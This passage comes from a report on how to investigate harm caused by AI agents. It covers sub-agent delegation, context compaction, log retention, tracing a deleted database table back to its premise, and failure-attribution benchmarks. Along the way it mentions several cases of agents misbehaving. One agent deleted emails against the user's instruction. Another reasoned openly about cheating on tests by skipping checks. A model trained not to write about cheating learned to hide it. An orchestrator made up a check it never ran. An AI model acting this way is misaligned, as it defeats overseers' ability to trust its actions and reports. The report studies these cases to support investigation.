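The orchestrator can check the result more directly by doing some of the work itself. In one of OpenAI's code examples, two sub-agents each look up a project proposal. The developer also tells the orchestrator to look up one of the proposals and use the result to check the final comparison. This would catch a wrong figure for that proposal, but not for the other.

OpenAI's multi-agent service encrypts the messages that agents send one another, so an outside reader can't tell what they said. In the sample record, the orchestrator's call to create a sub-agent contains an encrypted string in place of the brief. The service also doesn't support summaries of the models' reasoning in multi-agent mode.

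The sub-agents' answers are easier to read. OpenAI's sample code prints text from sub-agents as they produce it, separately from the encrypted messages. The orchestrator can also request a list of agents with the last task message sent to each, and this list might include a readable copy of a brief. If it doesn't, an investigator could have the sub-agent's answer without knowing what the orchestrator asked.

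### What parallel agents don't tell each other

When several sub-agents work at the same time, each may make assumptions that the others need to know. Suppose one agent writes code that stores dates in universal time, while another writes code that reads them as local time. Each could accurately report that its part works, and the fault would appear only when someone combines the parts.

Neither transcript contains an obvious mistake. An investigator has to compare the two and notice that the agents made incompatible assumptions, which they may never have written down. If the brief didn't specify a time zone, each agent's choice was also reasonable by itself. The problem comes partly from how the orchestrator divided the work, although it never decided anything about time zones.

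In 2025, Anthropic described a version of its Research feature in which the lead agent waited for each group of sub-agents to finish and couldn't redirect them while they worked. The sub-agents couldn't coordinate with each other either, so one that found early that the whole plan was wrong had no way to tell the others.

Newer systems let agents exchange messages. In OpenAI's service, an agent can send a message to another agent, and a parent can give an existing sub-agent a new task. A Claude Code sub-agent with the messaging tool receives a list of the other named agents, but Anthropic notes that the list omits agents named after the sub-agent started.

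A message channel helps only if an agent realizes that another agent needs to know something. The agent that stores dates in universal time might not mention it, because the choice seems obvious. Sending every detail isn't a good solution either. In early tests of the Research feature, agents distracted each other with excessive updates.

Agents can also communicate by reading and editing the same code or notes. They then see what another agent wrote, but not necessarily why. Claude Code can give sub-agents separate copies of the code so that they don't overwrite each other's work, but then they can't see each other's edits until someone merges the copies.

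Saved notes can make a sub-agent's context differ even more from the orchestrator's. A developer can give a Claude Code sub-agent its own persistent memory, while the orchestrator's automatic memory stays out of the sub-agent's context. The sub-agent could therefore act on a month-old note that appears in neither the brief nor the orchestrator's context.

OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the last or when agents would compete to change the same resource. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its multi-agent approach was a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, and that most coding tasks had less work that could be done in parallel than research did.

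### When compaction removes a report

Compaction can remove a sub-agent's report before the orchestrator has used it, depending on when the report arrives. According to GitHub, its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, starts compaction in the background when the context is about 80% full and summarizes the conversation up to that point. It also keeps any original user instructions, the current plans and to-do lists, and messages that arrive while compaction is running.

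If a sub-agent's report enters the context just before the snapshot, the orchestrator afterwards has only what the summary includes of it. Had the report arrived a minute later, the orchestrator would still have the full text. Two runs with identical reports could take different paths because one sub-agent finished slightly sooner.

Copilot CLI saves a copy of each compaction summary, which users can read later, but that copy can't restore a finding that the summary omitted. If the sub-agent's report existed only in the orchestrator's context, the orchestrator would have to repeat the work or continue without the finding.

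Anthropic's simulation assumes that compaction reduces the conversation to 12% of its length. If the 420-token report shrank in proportion, it would end up at about 50 tokens, less than 1% of the 6,100 tokens in the original files. This is only a rough illustration of how quickly the losses from delegation and compaction can compound, because a real summary might keep nearly all of an important report and nothing of an unimportant one.

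Receiving many reports can also trigger compaction sooner. Anthropic warns that many sub-agents returning detailed results can use up a lot of the main context. An orchestrator that sends out ten sub-agents to save space might receive ten long reports at about the same time and compact them before it has compared them.

Claude Code stores each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file, which doesn't change when the main conversation is compacted. The sub-agent's report should therefore still be available after the orchestrator loses it, but the orchestrator needs a reason to look for the report and a way to find it. Once the main conversation has been compacted and restarted, the orchestrator can't reach an earlier sub-agent by name until it has used that agent's ID.

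Claude Code usually runs sub-agents in the background, so the main conversation may also be compacted while a sub-agent is still working. The orchestrator could then receive an accurate report but no longer have a record of why it asked for it. It might, for example, mistake a finding meant to rule out one possible cause of a bug for a recommendation to fix something else.

The orchestrator's context may also have been compacted before it delegates. If the summary dropped the user's rule, the orchestrator can't put it in the brief. A fork started at that point would presumably lack the rule too, because it copies the orchestrator's compacted context. To tell whether a rule missing from a brief was lost in the delegation or earlier, an investigator should check whether the orchestrator still had the rule when it wrote the brief.

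A rule that reaches the sub-agent can still be lost before the job ends, because sub-agents compact their own contexts when those fill up. OpenAI's service also applies compaction to each agent separately.

Saving important text to a file reduces these risks. In Anthropic's 2025 Research system, the lead agent saved its plan to memory before creating sub-agents, because the system would cut off the agent's context at 200,000 tokens. A developer could also have each sub-agent write its full findings to a file and return a short message with the file's location.

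### Why developers delegate anyway

Delegation can prevent some of the losses that compaction causes. In Anthropic's simulation, the orchestrator's call and the returned report take up 500 tokens, while reading the files directly would take 6,100. Over 20 similar jobs, that would be 10,000 tokens instead of 122,000. An orchestrator that read everything itself could be close to compaction by then, while one that delegated would still have the user's original instructions in its context.

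The whole system doesn't use fewer tokens, however. The sub-agent in the simulation uses 3,790 tokens on instructions and tool descriptions before it reads a file, and every new sub-agent repeats some of this overhead. GitHub made Copilot CLI delegate more selectively for similar reasons, and gives the example of a simple change that takes three steps with a helper agent when it should take one.

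Delegation can also produce better answers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Claude Opus 4 agent leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. When asked to name the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

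It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from giving each agent a separate context. The company found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Its multi-agent systems typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for single agents. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed some of the gap, although it would have been more likely to run out of context.

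An investigator may find a sub-agent's transcript easier to follow than the same work in the middle of a long session, because the transcript begins with the brief, covers one job and ends with the report. Compacting the main conversation can't shorten it. In the payment example, the transcript would show that the sub-agent never opened the database log, even if the report didn't mention this.

That advantage depends on someone keeping the sub-agent's transcript, which Anthropic states Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default. Without it, an investigator is worse off than with a single long session, because the main transcript contains the brief and the report but none of the work in between.

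### How often delegation loses something

The providers' guides give examples of vague briefs and duplicated work, but no figures for how often a brief drops a user's rule or a report misstates what a sub-agent did. Anthropic's 90.2% result doesn't provide those figures either, because it measures the quality of answers, and a team of agents can produce a good answer even if several of its reports leave out important doubts.

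The compaction studies provide an indirect comparison. Chen's models kept fewer rules when they had to write shorter summaries, and a brief is often shorter than a summary. But the orchestrator may still have the full rule in its context when it writes the brief, and it only has to describe one job. This could make it more likely to include a relevant rule, or it could leave the rule out because the rule is part of the user's wider request. The survival rates from compaction don't show which happens more often.

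Researchers could adapt Chen's experiment with edited summaries into a direct test. They would have an orchestrator delegate a job to which a rule applies, then record whether the brief includes the rule and whether the sub-agent breaks it. If the brief omits the rule, they would add it to the same brief and repeat the job.

To test a sub-agent's report, researchers would need to compare each claim with the sub-agent's transcript, including its failed searches and unresolved doubts. They could then add a missing doubt back to the report and see whether the orchestrator acts differently. In the payment example, adding "I couldn't open the database log" might lead the orchestrator to check the log before restarting anything.

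## What is logged, by whom, and for how long

Nobody can check a sub-agent's report against its transcript, or a compaction summary against the text it replaced, unless someone kept the original. The model can no longer read text that compaction removed, but the user, the company running the agent or the model provider may still have a copy.

With Anthropic's context editing, the developer's software sends the complete conversation, and Anthropic's server clears old tool results or reasoning just before the model reads it. The developer's copy doesn't change. Each response gives only counts of what the server cleared, such as the eight tool uses (50,000 tokens) and three turns of reasoning (15,000 tokens) in Anthropic's example.

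A developer who saves the messages but not these counts has a record of the full conversation but no sign that the model read a shorter one. An investigator who has the counts and the settings could work out which results were cleared, because the server clears the oldest first.

Anthropic's client-side compaction is riskier for the record because it replaces the list of messages in the developer's own program. If that list is the only log, the older messages are lost. If compaction starts while a tool call is still pending, the software also removes that call before the model writes the summary, and the model repeats the call later if it still needs the result.

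OpenAI lets developers continue a conversation in two ways. A developer can send the accumulated items with every request, so she has the history except for anything she drops after a compaction. Or she can send only the new message and the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's server supplies the rest from its stored copy. If she used the second method and saved only her own requests, she would have the user's side of the conversation and little else.

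Claude Code saves its transcripts on the user's machine and keeps the older messages there after compaction. When a user reopens a compacted session, however, the model gets only the last summary, the messages which that compaction left alone, and everything since, according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*. An investigator should therefore read the transcript file rather than reopen the session and question the agent.

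### Who can hold which part

The table shows what each party could have. Whether they do depends on the product and its settings.

| Part of the record | User | Company running the agent | Operator of a tool, such as an email service | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | Yes, in the chat or a local transcript | Yes, if its software saves them | Only what the agent sends to the tool | Yes, until it deletes them |
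| Tool outputs | Yes, if the agent runs locally | Yes, if its software saves them | Its own results | Those sent to the model |
| Raw reasoning | Often only in encrypted form | Often only in encrypted form | No | Yes, until it deletes it |
| Summaries of reasoning | If the product shows them | If the provider returns them | No | Yes, until it deletes them |
| Compaction summaries | If readable and saved | If readable and saved | No | If its server wrote or received them |
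| Sub-agent transcripts | Yes, if the agent runs locally | Yes, if its software saves them | Only the calls to its tool | The requests each sub-agent sent |

The tool operator has the smallest part of the record, but that part can be valuable because it doesn't come from the agent's own software. Yue's email service, for example, might have a record of when each message went to the trash. Unlike the agent's apology, that record could establish how many emails the agent deleted, though it wouldn't explain why.

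An agent's own log can be incomplete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a proposal for investigating harm that involves agents, gives the example of an agent that works through a browser. Its log may consist of screenshots, which might not show whether the user or the agent had agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session. The paper therefore recommends that developers record a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it.

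A provider may have every request from an orchestrator and its sub-agents, but it needs identifiers to tell which requests belong together. It doesn't have anything that stayed on the user's machine, such as the part of a long command output that the scaffold cut before sending the rest to the model.

### How long the copies last

Claude Code is the best documented example. Anthropic says Claude Code's local files are plain text and include whatever passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text. They can also include the system prompt, the tool definitions and the instruction files Claude Code loaded. The server-side retention periods in the table come from Anthropic's *Data usage*, as of May 2026.

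| Record | Default retention | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts on the user's machine, including those of sub-agents | 30 days | The user can set any period from one day upwards, or turn transcripts off |
| Transcripts of sessions the user started or last continued in the Claude Desktop or Cowork apps | No age limit | A separate setting, or a company policy |
| Claude Code's automatic memory notes | Until someone deletes them | The agent may also edit them |
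| Copy on Anthropic's servers, commercial customers | 30 days | Some enterprise customers can have zero data retention |
| Copy on Anthropic's servers, consumers | 30 days, or five years if the user lets Anthropic train on the data | The user's privacy setting |
| Transcripts a user sends with the feedback command | Five years | |
| OpenClaw sessions on the host machine | 30 days once a session is stale | The user's settings |

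Two people running the same agent on the same task could therefore have very different records a year later if one used the command line and the other the desktop app. Willison (2025) called the 30-day deletion a "nasty default" and avoided it by setting the retention period to 99,999 days.

Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for an open-source tool that collects these transcripts, reports that 330 of the 345 sessions listed in Claude Code's prompt history on one developer's machine had no surviving transcript. We can't tell from one machine what is typical, but a 30-day limit would produce this result for anyone who has used the product for a year.

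The prompt history survived because the cleanup doesn't cover it. Anthropic's *Esplora la directory .claude*, the Italian version of its guide to these files, describes the history as a record of every prompt the user typed, with the time and the project. This helps anyone investigating a lost instruction. If Yue had typed her approval rule into Claude Code, the rule and the time she typed it would still be on her machine months later, although the summaries and the record of the agent's actions might not be.

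A memory note can stay in use long after Claude Code has deleted the session that would show where the note came from.

According to Anthropic's guide, sub-agent transcripts are deleted along with the main one, but SkyWalking found that 12 of 41 session folders had no main transcript and still had all of their sub-agent files. In those sessions, an investigator could read what the sub-agents did but not how the orchestrator interpreted their work.

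Companies can also misjudge which retention rules apply to them. Anthropic lets enterprise customers choose how long it keeps their chats, projects and artifacts, with a minimum of 30 days. Anthropic says this choice doesn't apply to its Managed Agents service or to features that run Claude Code in the cloud. A company that chose two years for its chats might wrongly assume that the same period applied to its agents' sessions.

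### Reasoning that the deployer never receives

Apache SkyWalking found that Claude Code's transcripts contain the user's prompts, the model's messages and the tool calls, but that the reasoning text is usually empty. Keeping the transcripts longer doesn't recover this missing text. Claude Code can also send events to a company's monitoring software, but those events omit the reasoning under every setting.

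OpenAI's encrypted reasoning has the same effect. A company can save everything it receives from either provider, including any readable summaries, and still not have the text of the model's reasoning.

Like a compaction summary, a published summary of reasoning may leave out the sentence that mattered. Suppose an agent's reasoning included "she asked me to wait, but she has probably approved this by now." A summary that read "deciding which old emails to remove" would be accurate but would hide the mistake. The company has only the summary, so it couldn't check it against the full reasoning.

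It should still save the encrypted blocks, in case the provider has the key and is willing to decrypt them. The blocks also matter for rerunning the agent. Anthropic warns that, on its newer models, editing an earlier turn can invalidate the reasoning blocks in every later one. An investigator who deletes a suspect sentence and reruns the model may therefore remove the later reasoning too, and she can't be sure which deletion changed the result.

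Even the full text might not give the real reason for an action. Ezell and colleagues point to evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. They also cite an OpenAI study in which penalizing a model during training for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

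Reasoning traces are still worth keeping. In the same OpenAI work, an agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat on a test by skipping the checks. A trace like that is strong evidence, because a model is unlikely to write out a plan it isn't following. A trace that shows no such plan is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't have one. If a company could keep only the traces or the model's exact inputs, it would do better to keep the inputs, because an investigator can change an input and see whether the action changes.

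### The smallest record that would close the gaps

Most of what an investigator needs is text that the scaffold already handles. The scaffold has to save that text and the links between its pieces in a form that later steps can't overwrite.

The basic record is an append-only file, meaning the software adds new entries but never changes old ones. Claude Code's transcripts seem to work this way. SkyWalking reports no case of a transcript getting shorter, and when a user resumed a session after 659 hours, the software added the new entries to the old file.

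For each compaction, the scaffold should save the text that went in, the summarization prompt, the exact model version and the summary that came out. The input and output show what the model lost. The prompt and version let an investigator repeat the compaction many times to see whether losing the rule was typical or a fluke. If the summary took effect later than the model wrote it, the scaffold should also record when it took effect.

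Claude Code already saves some of this. Anthropic's example log entry for a compaction records the trigger and the number of tokens beforehand (167,189), but not the prompt or the model. The summary is in the next entry. On the machine that SkyWalking examined, each of the 27 compactions also had a pointer to the last message before it, so the input should be recoverable.

Each entry normally links to the one before it, but at a compaction this link is empty and that pointer is in a different field. A program that follows only the normal links would stop there and treat the summary as the start of the conversation. Sorting the entries by time would also give the wrong order, because the summaries had slightly earlier timestamps than the compactions that produced them.

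Logs of delegation need identifiers that connect each brief and report to the transcripts of both the orchestrator and the sub-agent. Claude Code gives every sub-agent an ID and uses it to name the transcript file, and SkyWalking could match those files to the orchestrator's calls. But when a sub-agent started another sub-agent, the link between them was recorded only in a small separate file. Anyone who copied only the transcripts would lose that link. Large tool outputs are also stored in separate files, so an investigator should copy the whole folder.

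The links stop at the end of a session. If a user clears the conversation and continues the same task, Claude Code starts a new transcript with no pointer to the old one. A complete record would need an identifier for the task as well as for the session.

The last requirement is that every memory note cite the session and the message, file or report it came from. Anthropic suggests telling sub-agents to write down "what you found and where". This would lead an investigator to the right part of the code, but not to the session in which the agent drew its conclusion. Since notes are kept longer than transcripts, the scaffold would also have to keep the passage each note is based on for as long as it keeps the note.

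The record should include the system prompt too. SkyWalking found copies of it in 42 of 44 sessions in a second collection of transcripts, but only from version 2.1.259 of Claude Code onwards. None of the 56,505 older entries had one. A software update can therefore change whether a company can reconstruct what its agent read, even if nobody there notices the update.

### What the tracing standard covers

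Many companies collect logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It represents each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that caused it. This suits delegation because a sub-agent's work can appear under the orchestrator's call.

In 2025, OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI defined spans for calling a model, running a tool and invoking an agent, with fields for the model's name, the conversation and the number of tokens. Software that followed the conventions recorded the text of messages only if the developer asked for it. The conventions defined no operation for compaction. A developer could record one as an ordinary model call, but nothing in the trace would mark its output as replacing everything before it.

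A product's default settings can reduce the record further. According to SkyWalking, the events that Claude Code sends through OpenTelemetry hide the user's prompts and the model's replies by default and omit the inputs to tools. Even when a developer turns on logging of this content, the software cuts off text at about 60 KB. With the defaults, a company could see when an agent called a tool, how long the call took and what it cost, but not what the agent asked the tool to do. The local transcripts are much better evidence, so a company that relies on its monitoring system should copy them before they expire.

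### What incident researchers and EU law ask for

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to save complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and for the other parts of the system. The records should include timestamps, anonymized user and session identifiers, and the identity of the model or component. Developers should also log changes to each model version and to the scaffold, and tell investigators the exact version and settings involved.

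The proposal doesn't name compaction or sub-agents, but its general rules would cover both. The closest items in its list of possible causes are "inadequate memory capacity" and an agent that forgets its goal. The logs would include compaction summaries, because each is an output of one model call and an input to the next, and sub-agents, because the researchers ask for the logs of every model in a system. They don't ask for the link between a summary and the text it replaced, so a company could comply in full and still leave an investigator to work out from thousands of entries which call was a compaction.

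They recommend keeping logs for an initial period, which the developer extends if an incident needs investigating, and keeping them longer for risky uses such as financial decisions. This works when someone notices the harm quickly. If an agent deletes a file without telling anyone and nobody opens it for two months, a 30-day period ends before anyone knows to extend it.

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum for some systems. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products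 such as medical devices.

None of these articles mentions compaction or sub-agents. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks, which would seem to include a compaction that drops a safety rule, but a company could reasonably read the article more narrowly. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category. An agent that tidies a private inbox almost certainly does, and so do most coding agents. A company that used Claude Code's command-line version within a high-risk system would have to change the 30-day default or store its logs elsewhere to keep them for six months.

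A separate set of EU rules requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which a report should include the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". That condition is sensible, since providers can't report what they don't have, but it also means that a provider with poor logs has less to report unless another rule requires it to keep good ones.

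### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Storage cost is the weakest objection to keeping the logs. Willison's Claude Code logs took up 379 MB, and the nearly 3,000 files on the machine that SkyWalking examined came to about 1.1 GB. At 1.1 GB each, ten thousand employees would need about 11 terabytes, which is a small expense for a company of that size.

Costs rise quickly only if a company saves the complete input of every model call separately. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and each adds 1,000 tokens to its history. The separate inputs would come to

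1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

although the history has only 100,000 different ones. An append-only history stores each message once. With a record of every compaction and every other change to the context, an investigator could rebuild any of the 100 inputs from about a fiftieth of the text. Protecting and searching the logs would probably cost more than storing them.

Privacy is a more serious concern. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a file of passwords, the passwords end up in the transcript, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. A full record of Yue's run would contain the emails of everyone who had written to her, none of whom agreed to appear in an AI agent's log. Keeping these records longer gives thieves and curious colleagues more time to find them.

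Ezell and colleagues answer that incident reports can use redacted logs, while the developer keeps the full version for investigators who need it. Software can remove text that matches a known pattern, as Anthropic does with access keys when users agree to share a transcript. But private letters don't follow a pattern, and redaction might remove the sentence that misled the agent.

A better compromise may be to keep different parts of the record for different periods. The user's standing instructions, the briefs and the compaction summaries are short and explain a lot, while tool results take up most of the space and probably contain most of the private data. A company could delete the tool results after a month and keep the rest for a year. Some privacy risk would remain, because summaries and briefs can also contain private information.

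Customers with zero data retention have chosen privacy over later investigation, which may be the right choice for a hospital or a law firm. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full inquiry may be impossible in these cases, and suggest that providers restrict who is eligible for zero retention. When the provider keeps no logs, a customer can keep its own. This protects the customer against the provider's mistakes, but the customer still can't read the encrypted reasoning.

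Providers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Raw reasoning could help a competitor train a rival model, and a scaffold's prompts may have taken months to develop. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators examine such material on the provider's premises or through a restricted connection, as government institutes in Britain and the United States have done when testing models before release. An investigator could then check whether the reasoning mentioned the user's rule without taking a copy.

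This answers the commercial objection fairly well, but the public must still rely on the few people with access. The researchers acknowledge that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse the material, and that nothing yet ensures that private findings lead to public accountability. They also note that companies are unsure how detailed logs would affect their legal liability. A lawyer might well advise a company not to create a record that could be used against it, and voluntary recommendations give the company little reason to ignore that advice.

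## Tracing an action back to the premise behind it

By the time an agent does something harmful, its context may contain thousands of statements. Even with a complete log, an investigator has to work out which of them led to the action and where each one came from. The following constructed example shows how she can do this and how much it depends on the records kept.

### A deleted table

A company asks an orchestrator agent to tidy up an old database before moving it to a new server. The orchestrator sends a sub-agent to check whether anything still uses a table called `orders_2019`. The sub-agent searches the company's main code repository, finds no mention of the table, and reports that it "appears unused". The next compaction summary changes this to "safe to drop". Two compactions later, the orchestrator drops the table, deleting all its data. The finance department then finds that its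 yearly tax report no longer works, because a script in another repository was reading the table.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| User's request | Remove the tables we no longer use. |
| Sub-agent's search | No matches for `orders_2019` in the main repository. |
| Sub-agent's report | `orders_2019` appears unused. |
| First summary | `orders_2019` is unused and safe to drop. |
| Second summary | Safe to drop: `orders_2019`. |
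| Third summary | To do: drop `orders_2019` (safe). |
| Orchestrator's command | `DROP TABLE orders_2019` |

The sub-agent hedged its claim. The largest change in meaning came in the first summary, which the scaffold requested and perhaps no user ever read. The second and third summaries hardly changed the first.

### From the command back to its sources

The investigator starts at the `DROP` command and recovers the effective context, which includes the third summary and everything added since. If the company kept the minimum record described earlier, this mostly means sorting files. The sub-agent's report isn't in that context, so the orchestrator had no access to the word "appears" when it wrote the command.

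She then lists every statement in the input that could have supported the command. Suppose there are three: the user's request to remove unused tables, the claim in the summary that `orders_2019` is safe to drop, and a recent database listing that dates the table's last change to January 2020.

An action that follows a compaction doesn't necessarily depend on the summary, even when the summary's wording is closest to the command. Agents also act on what they find in files and databases. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 resume half-finished coding tasks from the state of the files, without the earlier history or a summary of it. The agent still solved between 58% and 72% of the tasks, depending on how far the work had got.

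Next, she traces each statement as far back as the record goes. She traces the request to the user's first message and the date to the output of a database command. She traces "safe to drop" through the second summary and then the first to the sub-agent's report, and from there to the search in the sub-agent's transcript.

A distinctive name such as `orders_2019` makes these links easy to find, but similar wording in two summaries doesn't prove that one came from the other. In Min and Chen's AppWorld runs, only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary. Each summary still contained about four unsupported items because the model kept writing new ones. The investigator should therefore check whether the earlier statement was in the summarizer's input and whether anything else there could have produced the same line.

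She can then label each statement *observed* if a tool output contains it, *instructed* if a user or another authorized party asked for it, *inferred* if a model concluded it from evidence in the record, or *without source* if nothing in the record supports it.

| Statement | Where the trail ends | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tables we no longer use | User's first message | Instructed |
| The table last changed in January 2020 | Output of a database command | Observed |
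| The main repository doesn't mention the table | Sub-agent's search results | Observed |
| The table appears unused | Sub-agent's report | Inferred |
| The table is safe to drop | First summary | Without source |

The last label is correct even though "safe to drop" came from "appears unused". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, distinguishes derivation from support. A statement *derives* from an earlier one if a model produced it by transforming the earlier one. The earlier statement *supports* the later one only if it gives good grounds for it. "Safe to drop" derives from "appears unused" but isn't supported by it, because a table that no program uses may still contain records that the company needs for an audit. The investigator should record both facts, because the derivation shows where the mistake entered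 and the lack of support shows that it was a mistake.

Finally, she tests whether the premise mattered, for instance by rerunning the agent many times with and without "safe to drop". If she can't rerun it, she can check whether the agent's last reasoning before the command mentions the line, although a model may act on a statement without mentioning it.

### With less of the record

How far the investigator gets depends on which parts of the record survive.

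| Available record | What she can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | The sub-agent searched one repository, its report left out that limit, and the first summary turned a guess into a claim of safety | Whether the agent would have dropped the table without that claim |
| Summaries only | The claim was in the context from the first compaction onwards | Whether it came from the user, the sub-agent or the summarizer |
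| Action log only | When the command ran, under which account, and which commands came before it | What the model had in its context, and why it acted |

With the full record, she can recommend specific fixes. Sub-agents could list the places they searched, the summarization prompt could require the model to keep words such as "appears", and the scaffold could ask for approval before any `DROP` command. If the scaffold saved the exact input to the last model call, she can also test which of these fixes would have prevented the deletion.

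If she has only the summaries, she can't rule out that the user wrote "yes, that one's safe to drop" shortly before the first compaction. The summary would then be accurate, and the agent would have done as asked. A careless sub-agent, a careless summarizer and a mistaken user would all leave the same three summaries. She could reasonably report that the agent relied on an unverified claim, but not whose claim it was. If the summaries are encrypted, she is not much better off than with the action log.

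She can still use the action log to rule out some explanations. If it includes the sub-agents' commands, it would show a search of the main repository but not of the one that contained the finance script. She could conclude that no agent looked there during the run, which is useful to the company whatever the agent's reasons were. But she couldn't conclude that the agent failed to get permission, because any permission would have been in the conversation, not the commands.

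### Asking the agent why it acted

Asking the orchestrator why it dropped the table, instead of tracing the decision, can produce a false explanation. It might reply, "I confirmed that nothing referenced the table before removing it," but its context contains only a statement that the table is safe to drop. The model made up a check of the kind that would normally come before such a statement. No agent did this check, and the orchestrator no longer has the report that would show that.

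The model answers from whatever context remains when someone asks. If another compaction has happened since the deletion, even the line about safety may be gone, and the question may be the model's main evidence that it dropped the table. The agent's apology to Yue had the same weakness, because her question had just restated the rule. An agent can give a wrong reason this way without intending to deceive, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording whether it recovered the reason or invented it.

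In their survey, Wang and colleagues grade the links in a record by how they were made. The software itself records *instrumented* links, such as the fact that a tool returned a particular output. A person or a model adds *inferred* links afterwards. *Declared* links, ranked weakest, are the agent's own statements about what it relied on. Wang and colleagues also count reasons taken from a reasoning trace as declared.

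The investigator could improve the test by restoring the exact context from just before the command and asking the question at that point. The model would then at least have the same premises as when it acted. Its answer would still be new text written in response to a new question, so it would not be a record of the computation that produced the command.

An answer can still be a useful lead. If the agent claims that it checked a particular file, the investigator can look in the transcript for the command that opened it. She can also ask several copies of the restored agent the same question. If they give different reasons, at least some of those reasons are made up, but agreement proves little because every copy has the same misleading summary.

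### The decisive error

Most research in this area asks a narrower question, known as failure attribution: when several agents fail at a task, which of them made the mistake, and at which step? Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the question its usual form. Let τ be a run and Z(τ) its result, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone corrects agent i's mistake at step t and adjusts the later steps to match. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

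Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

In other words, correcting it would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

The researchers collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the same errors. It either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages results across automatically generated and hand-built systems, and across tests with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task.

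| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the responsible agent, but it was worse than guessing at finding the exact step. On the hand-built systems, though, its answer was within five steps of the right one 43% of the time, which could save a human reader a lot of work. All three methods' accuracy at finding the exact step fell to almost 0% on the longest logs, which had only 93 to 130 steps.

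A better model than GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026, still can't recover text that the logs omit. Who&When contains what each agent wrote, but not the input it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. A program between each system and its model saved every request and response, so the traces include each agent's full input.

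The most accurate method that used only the saved traces was an agent that searched them for relevant passages. It identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and the descriptions of the system, component accuracy fell to about 54% and step accuracy to about 17%. Removing the inputs alone lowered step accuracy to 19%, so the missing inputs accounted for most of the drop in step accuracy. This is the best direct evidence that a company should save what its agents read as well as what they wrote.

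When the investigating agent could rerun the system from suspect steps, its step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it found the right step in about six more of the 220 failures. Rerunning helps the agent choose between suspect steps, but it can't help much if the right step isn't among them.

The two benchmarks' rules could also place the blame for the deleted table on different steps. Under Who&When's rule, the decisive error might be the sub-agent's report, since adding "I searched only the main repository" to it could have prevented the deletion. Under TraceElephant's rule, the blame moves to a later step if a component there was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. If the orchestrator was responsible for checking before it deleted anything, its `DROP` command would be the decisive step. Either answer could be reasonable, because the rules reflect different ideas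 of responsibility.

The analysis could omit the first summary if the log doesn't treat compaction as a step. TraceElephant assigns steps to functional components rather than only to agents, so its definition could include a summarizer's steps. An investigator who uses such a tool should make sure the log records each compaction as a separate step.

### Better methods in 2026

Some newer methods work backwards from the failure, as the investigator does in the example. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first finds the step where the failure becomes visible, then traces the information in that step back to the steps that produced it. A language model then works forwards through those steps and marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. The method also looks for loops in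 which agents repeat work without progress. It keeps at most four candidates, and the model assesses whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

With GPT-4o, this method found the exact step in 32.8% of Who&When's hand-built cases and 50.0% of its generated ones. The previous best results were 29.3% and 45.6%. The gain on the hand-built cases amounts to two of 58 logs, so it could easily be chance. Tracing how the error spread made a larger difference. When the model skipped that step and chose its candidates directly from the log, accuracy fell to 19.0% and 29.4%. The method never reruns anything, so its final check is still a model's prediction of what would have happened.

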